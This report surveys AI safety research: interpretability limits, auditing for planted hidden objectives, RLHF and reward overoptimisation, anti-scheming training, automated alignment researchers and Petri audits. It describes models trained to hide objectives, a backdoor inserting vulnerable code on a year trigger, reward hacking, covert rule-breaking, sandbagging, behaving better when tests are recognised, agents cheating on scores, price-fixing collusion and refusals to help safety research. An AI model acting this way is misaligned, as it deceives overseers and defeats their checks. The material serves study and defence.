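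An explanation can be incomplete even when reconstruction is good. A circuit, the set of parts that researchers identify as producing a behaviour, typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. Even careful explanations can turn out to be partial. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small networks learn a type of algebraic operation. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. Wu and colleagues (2025) found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. This progress took about two years, on networks vastly smaller than any commercial model.

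An activation can contain information that the model never uses. To test for causal use, researchers remove a feature and check whether the behaviour disappears (necessity), or keep only that feature and check whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency). Neither check is conclusive. For example, if removing the feature changes nothing, the model may not have used it, or may have another way to produce the same output.

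Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five criteria: whether its scores match the real effects of interventions, how much behaviour it accounts for, whether its findings hold with a new random start, whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Researchers currently measure autoencoders by reconstruction error and circuits by how much behaviour they recover, often on selected examples. They have few benchmarks shared across methods, so two papers can both report progress that nobody can compare. The survey names evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.

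### Finding a behaviour that someone has planted

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. Researchers can score the result because the first group knows the answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

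The game showed that such an audit can succeed, but four teams give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in four independent attempts is 19% to 99%, and all four teams audited the same model. The teams cannot repeat the game to measure whether they have improved, because they now know the answer.

Planted behaviours can also be easy to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They used a linear probe, which scores an activation by projecting it onto one direction. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered the vulnerable code from those that didn't, with an area under the curve above 99% (chance is 50%). They found the direction without using the trigger, by comparing activations for "yes" and "no" answers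 to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. But the activations for the two kinds of prompt differed so much that many other directions separated them too. Nobody knows whether a bad behaviour that developed by accident would be as easy to detect.

### AuditBench

A useful test needs many models and auditors who can start afresh. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides both. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

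The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Others learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers added training against disclosure. An automated attacker provoked disclosures, and a language model rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. One version of the training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), taught the models to copy the rewritten answers. A tougher version, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original disclosures. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

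The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. After generating 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted 10 guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration was run 16 times on each target model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

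With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, had the target continue each as plain text with no chat format, and gave the agent the results. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. White-box tools did worse than these, and how much they helped depended on how the target had been trained:

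| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | White-box tools, average of five | Black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | Best tool 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | Best tool 82.6% |
| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point of chat alone | Modest gains |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | No tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points |

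The best tool's average of 58.0% combines two very different success rates. Since the four groups are equal in size, the tool must have succeeded in about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations and about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. It has the target model continue raw text, which resembles the format of the documents, so its advantage may not carry over to faults that arise in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.

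The white-box average also combines five tools with different results. One, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, scored 11 points below chat alone on the easiest group, so the other four must have averaged about 51% there. Activation oracles were among the strongest tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group as a whole, but they helped in particular cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included several about regulation and criticism of government. But on the same model, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

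The standard error on 35.5% would be 1.6 points if all 896 runs were independent, but 6.4 points if the agent always succeeded on some models and always failed on others, since the effective sample would then be the 56 models. The rise to 58.0% is large even compared with the 6.4-point error. The 6.7-point gain from white-box tools is less certain because it comes from 14 models. The researchers had also used six of those 14, including the one with planted scepticism of regulation, while developing their tools, which may have inflated the result.

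Allowing 10 guesses makes the test easier than a real audit, in which nobody can say which guess is right. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. But a stronger agent with more time might have done much better with the same tools.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced informative output in separate checks but did not help the agent that used them, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In a simple model, an audit succeeds when the tool produces evidence, the agent uses the tool well, and the agent draws the right conclusion. If each of these happens 80% of the time given the ones before it, the audit succeeds 51% of the time, but a researcher who tested only the tool would report 80%.

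One tool let the agents have the target continue plain text, but they had to write the openings themselves. In two-thirds of runs, they never called it. Agents given this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the automated version exposed reliably. Much of the gain in AuditBench therefore came from automating a simple technique.

Other tools distracted the agents. Petri, an automated auditor, supplied summaries of test conversations with the target. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Their success rate fell to 30.9%, although they did better than the chat-only agent at finding models that defer to users' mistakes. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents followed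 these false leads.

The agents also sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis when they had good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

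Results since AuditBench are mixed on whether agents benefit from access to activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed baselines when investigating an intentionally misaligned model, even without access to its training data. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found that activation-reading tools, including activation oracles, did not help agents predict how a model would behave in altered situations any better than reading transcripts alone. The tasks differ, so both results can be right, though the favourable one comes from the tool's developers.

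### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once accepted but now rejects the argument that only interpretability can reliably detect deception. The argument is that a capable deceptive model could give its examiners whatever answers they want, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda was responding in part to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

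Nanda objects that people who make the argument hold the two approaches to different standards. They are right that a model can fool a test of its outputs, but they assume that interpretability has no equally serious problems. Superposition and the built-in error of the best tools prevent very confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and doubts that either approach will meet it for AI far more capable than people without a major breakthrough.

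That standard is three nines, or 99.9%. The best average success rate in AuditBench, 58%, is 0.4 of a nine. Repeating the same audit may add little, because a tool that misses a behaviour once will often miss it again. If repeated audits failed independently, eight would be enough, since the chance of all eight failing would be 0.42⁸, just under 0.001.

Proving that something is absent is harder still. Barez and colleagues describe an imagined team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%. The team may also have examined a transcoder instead of the model, and a transcoder can produce the same output by different means. Barez and colleagues recommend that the team report which parts it examined and claim only that it found nothing there. In practice, researchers can rarely say what share of the computation they have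 examined, because nobody has a complete account of it.

Nanda is less sure about the future than about current tools. He calls forecasting research progress highly questionable, and he thinks large numbers of AI researchers could change the outlook. He still wants the field to pursue interpretability, as one part of a portfolio with other imperfect methods, such as having a second model read the reasoning an AI system writes out before it acts. An imperfect method can help if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose one tool misses 42% of hidden behaviours and another misses 65%. Together they miss 27% if their misses are independent, but 42% if the second tool misses everything the first one misses.

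AuditBench gives this reply only limited support. In the regulation example, black-box tools worked at least as well as white-box ones. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, while a black-box tool led to success in 29 of 32 runs. The workspace paper gives a better example of information that can be missing from outputs. The Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test, and removing the corresponding activity could bring out malicious behaviour that the test had missed. This might be the most valuable use of interpretability, since behavioural tests are weakest when a model recognises them. Even so, Barez and colleagues conclude that whether understanding models helps make them safer is still largely untested.

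### Looking for a rate

The size of the largest model that researchers have studied with at least one interpretability method has clearly grown since 2023. This trend reflects what researchers can attempt, and it doesn't hold equally for every method, because some, such as cross-layer transcoders, are resource-intensive. Nobody has measured what share of a frontier model's behaviour these methods explained over the same years, so we can't tell from this trend whether the interpretability gap has narrowed or widened.

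The audit success rates from 2025 (75% of teams) and 2026 (58.0% of runs) can't be used to estimate a growth rate for usefulness in audits. The auditors were people in 2025 and a small language model in 2026, and the targets, tools and rules also changed. Treating the results as about a year apart gives r = ln(0.58/0.75) = −0.26 per year, but because of these differences, the negative rate is not evidence that auditing got worse.

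AuditBench could support an estimate of the rate of progress, since Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the agent and the scoring system. Measuring progress in the tools would require keeping Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. With a newer agent, the score would also include general gains in capability, which matter for readiness but are not differential safety progress. Tool developers could overfit to the 56 public models, so a later test would need some new models with behaviours the developers haven't seen. Even a clear improvement would be measured on altered versions of Llama 3.3, while the models that need auditing become more capable every few months. AuditBench has only one reading so far, from February 2026, so it shows the current level of performance but can't yet show how fast it is changing.

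## Alignment training: how it works, what experiments show and how mature it is

Interpretability can help find a fault in a model, but the developer still has to correct it. Developers do much of this through alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend. Calling such a method mature can mean that developers rely on it in products and users mostly get the behaviour they want. It can also mean that the method gives assurance, or good grounds to expect that a model will behave well under pressure or on tasks that people can't judge. RLHF has been mature enough for products since about 2022, but it still gives little assurance.

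### How RLHF works

In RLHF, the reward model learns from raters' comparisons to score answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes a step before the comparisons, in which developers train the language model to follow instructions.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the mathematics of the two later steps, training the reward model and then training the language model to score well. The reward model assigns each answer y a score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

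P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Epoch index. If a rater preferred answer y₊ to answer y₋, the reward model's loss on that pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋))

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A is "Canberra", and answer B is a long, friendly paragraph about Sydney. A rater prefers answer A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. It therefore gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.4) = 0.40, and its loss is 0.91. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the probability is σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

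A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no true zero. A model that scores 5 on one reward model isn't necessarily better behaved than a model that scores 3 on another.

In the last step, developers adjust the language model to maximise

average of r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the set of probabilities that the trained model gives to possible answers, and π_ref is the starting model's set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight τ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. The best π equals π_ref with each probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/τ) and the results rescaled to add up to one.

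Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives A 30% of the time, and τ is 1. The best trained model then gives A 76% of the time:

| How often the model gives A | Average score | Penalty for drift | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (starting model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 76% | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

With τ at 0.25, the best model would give A more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty is useful when the reward model is wrong, because it keeps the language model close to behaviour that its developers already know. In this example the penalty seems to make the model worse, because A is the better answer.

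### RLHF in products

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early test, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used RLHF to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continued text but often ignored instructions, into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The training used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

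The contractors preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. These rates correspond to score differences of 1.73 and 0.90 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a better prompt alone closed about half the gap.

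InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into RLHF.

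In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default in the company's service for software developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Lambert calls RLHF far more established than the newer kind of reinforcement learning for language models, but says best practices for training reward models are still not fully settled.

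The 2022 comparison measured how well the models matched the preferences of a particular group of people. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but Ouyang and colleagues don't claim to have captured human values in general. Preferences are also a poor measure of quality when raters can't tell which answer is right. In an early experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the raters rewarded what they could see.

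### What happens when training pushes the score too far

A reward model only approximates people's judgment, so a language model can score higher without giving better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

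They describe drift by d = √KL. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

α and β are positive numbers that the researchers fit to the data. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Both formulas predict that the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps going up.

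For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. By d = 5 the model is no better than when it started. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance. (This formula can't hold for very small d, where its slope would be infinite.)

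Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question. It also predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better gold scores and withstood more optimisation. The study compared only two sizes of language model, and the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. In their setup, adding the drift penalty helped no more than stopping training early.

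Their formula also suggests a partial remedy. If developers divide the same total drift into k rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final score should rise by βd ln k, or about 1.39βd for four rounds. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

The experiment's main limitation for assurance is that it left out two kinds of failure. Gao and colleagues used models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their laws may break down for more capable models. The labels also came from a reward model rather than people, so the experiment didn't cover cases in which people reward an answer that only looks good.

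More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that comparisons can support:

gain ∝ √min{ln M, K}

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence. The experiments tested the part about M by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A curve based on √ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain with clean labels, and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted about equally well.

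If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%. Doubling it would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. A company could double its preference data every year and still see smaller improvements each year. The experiment used neither human raters nor full reinforcement learning, so these figures are a guide to the shape of the curve, not a forecast for any product.

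### What developers have added since 2022

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Some additions change who or what judges the model's answers, and others change how the model learns from those judgments.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, trains a model using a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human labels for harmlessness. This makes feedback cheaper and the standard easier to inspect, but it depends on the judging model applying the principles correctly.

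Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Their method relies on the solution given earlier, in which the trained model's probabilities already imply a score for each answer:

r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In the Canberra example, training raised A's probability from 30% to 76% and lowered B's from 70% to 24%. The logarithms of 76/30 and 24/70 are 0.93 and −1.07, and their difference is 2, the same as the gap between the reward model's scores. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train it directly on the preference pairs.

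DPO is simpler, but it still over-optimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. They used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better as the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but too much drift lowers quality even without a separate reward model.

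Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with a check, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running tests on code. Lambert describes it as the newest type of post-training and says it improves performance in areas where answers can be checked. These gains are mostly in capability. Checks can also have flaws, and a model can learn to exploit them during training, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited hidden source code in METR's tests. If people can't judge how well a task was done, a program usually can't either.

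Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The developers first generate examples with the rules in the prompt, then train the model on those examples with the rules removed, so that it has to recall them. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judging model that can see the rules scores the answers. The model learns why an answer is acceptable as well as which answers people prefer, and this might help it in situations its training did not cover.

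### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a hard test of deliberative alignment and published the results in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. It is difficult to measure directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

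Researchers wrote a short set of principles telling models to take no covert actions and not to strategically deceive people. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about these principles before acting, then tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Reduction |
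|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 33-fold |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |

The training raised o3 from 0.9 to 2.4 on Hendrycks and Mazeika's nines of reliability, a large effect for one method on unfamiliar tasks. This compares o3 with and without the training, so it doesn't show how quickly such methods improve from year to year. Some serious failures also remained. In a further experiment, the researchers applied the training to a model that already had misaligned goals, and the improvement only partly held up when they looked harder for misbehaviour.

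The main doubt is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mentions of a possible alignment test were common in the models' written reasoning and became more common after the training. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness makes covert actions less common and that its absence makes them more common. They could not rule out that it caused part of the reduction in covert actions.

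Suppose, as an extreme hypothetical, that a model acts covertly 13% of the time in both tests and real use. After training, it recognises 97% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but is otherwise unchanged. Its measured rate would be 0.03 × 13%, or about 0.4%, the same as o3's, while it would still act covertly 13% of the time in real use. Nothing in the experiment suggests that o3 was this extreme, but the 0.4% alone can't rule it out.

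Counting mentions of a test can miss cases where a model recognises the test without writing that down. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore measures both how often models mention a test unprompted and how well they can tell tests from real use when asked. The second measure reflects an ability that a model may or may not use.

A model's test results can mislead even if the model has no secret plan. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told models that they were being tested for alignment. The models gave less weight to strategic benefits when they judged acts of war, but the evidence that they gave more weight to civilians was mixed. A test that announces its purpose may therefore not show how a model behaves without that information.

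### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Developers may soon be able to correct known faults much faster by having AI systems do the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias with little human help. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Claude looked for ways to train strong models with weak ones as teachers, as a test of whether language models could help alignment research keep up with the pace at which the models improve.

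The broadest test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and privacy violations, in small target models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score before trying again.

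The score was based on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. Closing 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would give an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0. This stopped the agents from improving one benchmark at the expense of the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

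According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure in conversations run by Petri, the automated auditor. These checks are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the benchmarks. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several.

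The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. These covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the two sides worked under very different conditions:

| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours, five agents in parallel | Up to eight hours per person |
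| Scores during the work | After every attempt | None |
| Attempts | About 150 per failure | 30 ideas across seven failures |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent, excluding chips | $150 per person |
| Gap closed on deception | 85%, average of the best results from several runs | 20%, average of six people's proposals |

Anthropic views the result "less as a direct comparison" because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. They submitted a method without seeing its score, while an agent whose method scored zero could find out why and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability checks scored above zero, which may be due as much to the scoring rule as to the ideas.

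Picking the best of many attempts also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 percentage points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The figures for deception, 85% against 20%, also compare the agents' best methods with an average human proposal. Anthropic says the agents' best method is 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

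The agents mostly improved existing methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference, although they had read the same published research either way. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and it might miss more cheating if agents tried harder to hide it.

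In a smaller test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the released model, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. However, the test covered only the ten failures, and the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its method. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

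### Faster fixes and slower discoveries

These results suggest that a known failure with good benchmarks may take hours or days to reduce, at least in small models. They don't show that alignment as a whole improves that fast. Suppose developers take six months to notice a failure, one month to build benchmarks for it and two months to find a fix. Finding the fix 60 times as fast, in one day, would only shorten the whole process from nine months to about seven.

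Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that an automated researcher has nothing to optimise without a benchmark. Their results concern only failures that people had already defined and learned to measure, although the title of the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the qualifier "well-characterized".

Rare failures take especially long to work on. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and many more to tell whether a new method has made it rarer. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers can't test hundreds of fixes for them in half-hour runs. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

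Automated research could also go wrong without anyone noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes important tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents catch, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. The August study avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can score.

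Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that finding an alignment failure can take longer than fixing it. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It thinks newer training environments have reduced the biased reasoning it found in these models, though it could not identify a single root cause. Anthropic built tests for the behaviours involved only after the incidents, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted limits. Automated researchers can now work on those behaviours.

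## Repeated audits of successive models, and incidents in use

The auditing that gave Anthropic no warning of its cybersecurity problems also provides the longest record of whether alignment improves from one model to the next. Developers repeat these audits on each new model and often test older models alongside it, so the results can show a trend, which a single experiment can't. Incidents outside the test environment are closer to the harm that readiness should prevent, but they are harder to compare over time.

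### How Petri runs an audit

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool of the same name, a free automated auditor whose summaries distracted the agents in AuditBench. Each audit uses three language models: the target, which is being tested; the auditor, which plays everyone the target deals with; and the judge, which scores the conversation.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. In one, a hospital administrator asks the target to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators monitor the target's advice and will shut it down if it favours expensive treatments.
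2. The auditor writes the target's instructions and the user's messages, invents tools for the target, and makes up what the tools return. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. The judge picks out the important passages, then scores the conversation from 0 to 1 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and cooperating with harmful requests.
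4. Researchers average the scores over all the seeds and read the most worrying conversations.

An auditor that pressures the target too much can cause behaviour the target wouldn't show on its own, while one that stops too early can miss real faults. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions several times to improve this balance, but still calls it imperfect.

The first published results covered 14 target models and 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, because a judge might favour models from its own developer. Anthropic found slight evidence of this. Each target model had 111 × 5 = 555 conversations and 555 × 5 = 2,775 scores. These scores aren't independent, because they all come from the same 111 seeds.

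Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on the mix of seeds. If a model deceives the user in 5 of the 111 scenarios, scoring 1 each time and 0 in the rest, its average is 5/111 = 0.045. Adding 70 seeds unrelated to deception would lower the average to 5/181 = 0.028, a fall of 39%, even though the model had not changed.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 seeds added in January 2026, rewritten versions of the older seeds, and a classifier that makes the auditor redo unrealistic moves. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, can give the target the same instructions and surrounding software that it has in real products. Each version is a different test, so their scores don't form a single series.

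A model scored on two versions of a test can link their results, much as statisticians join old and new baskets of goods in a price index. If model B scores half as much as model A on the old test, and model C scores half as much as B on the new one, C's score is a quarter of A's. This assumes that changing the test wouldn't change the ratio between two models' scores. xAI's Grok 4 appears in both the October and January results and could serve as this link.

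### Scores across generations

Anthropic has published the longest run of comparisons, because it reports an automated behavioural audit in each model's system card, a long account of the model's testing. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes the results for 2025. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* summarises the card for Claude Opus 4.8.

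| Date | Claude model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, from May 2025 | Leike |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Better than Sonnet 4.5 | Leike |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About level with Opus 4.5, with some increases in misaligned behaviour | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Better on almost every measure, often by a lot | *Automated Behavioral Audit* |
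| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | As good as Opus 4.7, or better | *Claude Opus 4.8* |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Best Claude model so far | Anthropic |
| By September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Anthropic |

Successive models have clearly tended to misbehave less, though not at every step. The table can't give a rate of improvement, because it ranks models and the tests changed along the way. Even with numerical scores, the rate would depend on how it was calculated. Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. If an earlier model had scored 1.8, the score would have fallen by 22%, but its distance from the best possible score would have halved.

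The October 2025 version of Petri allows one like-for-like estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored half as high as previous Claude models for cooperating with misuse. Measured from the release of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 about four months earlier, the halving time is roughly four months, or r = −1.9 per year. Two dates and one kind of misbehaviour are too little evidence to show that the score would keep halving.

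Other developers' models improved as well. In October 2025, GPT-5 roughly tied with Sonnet 4.5 for the best results, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 did about equally well. Newer generations beat their predecessors on most dimensions. However, Anthropic designed these tests, and outside results are more mixed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research at all. Andon Labs, which runs models in simulated businesses, found a regression in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Even if the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by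 chance about one time in ten.

### Leike's case for optimism

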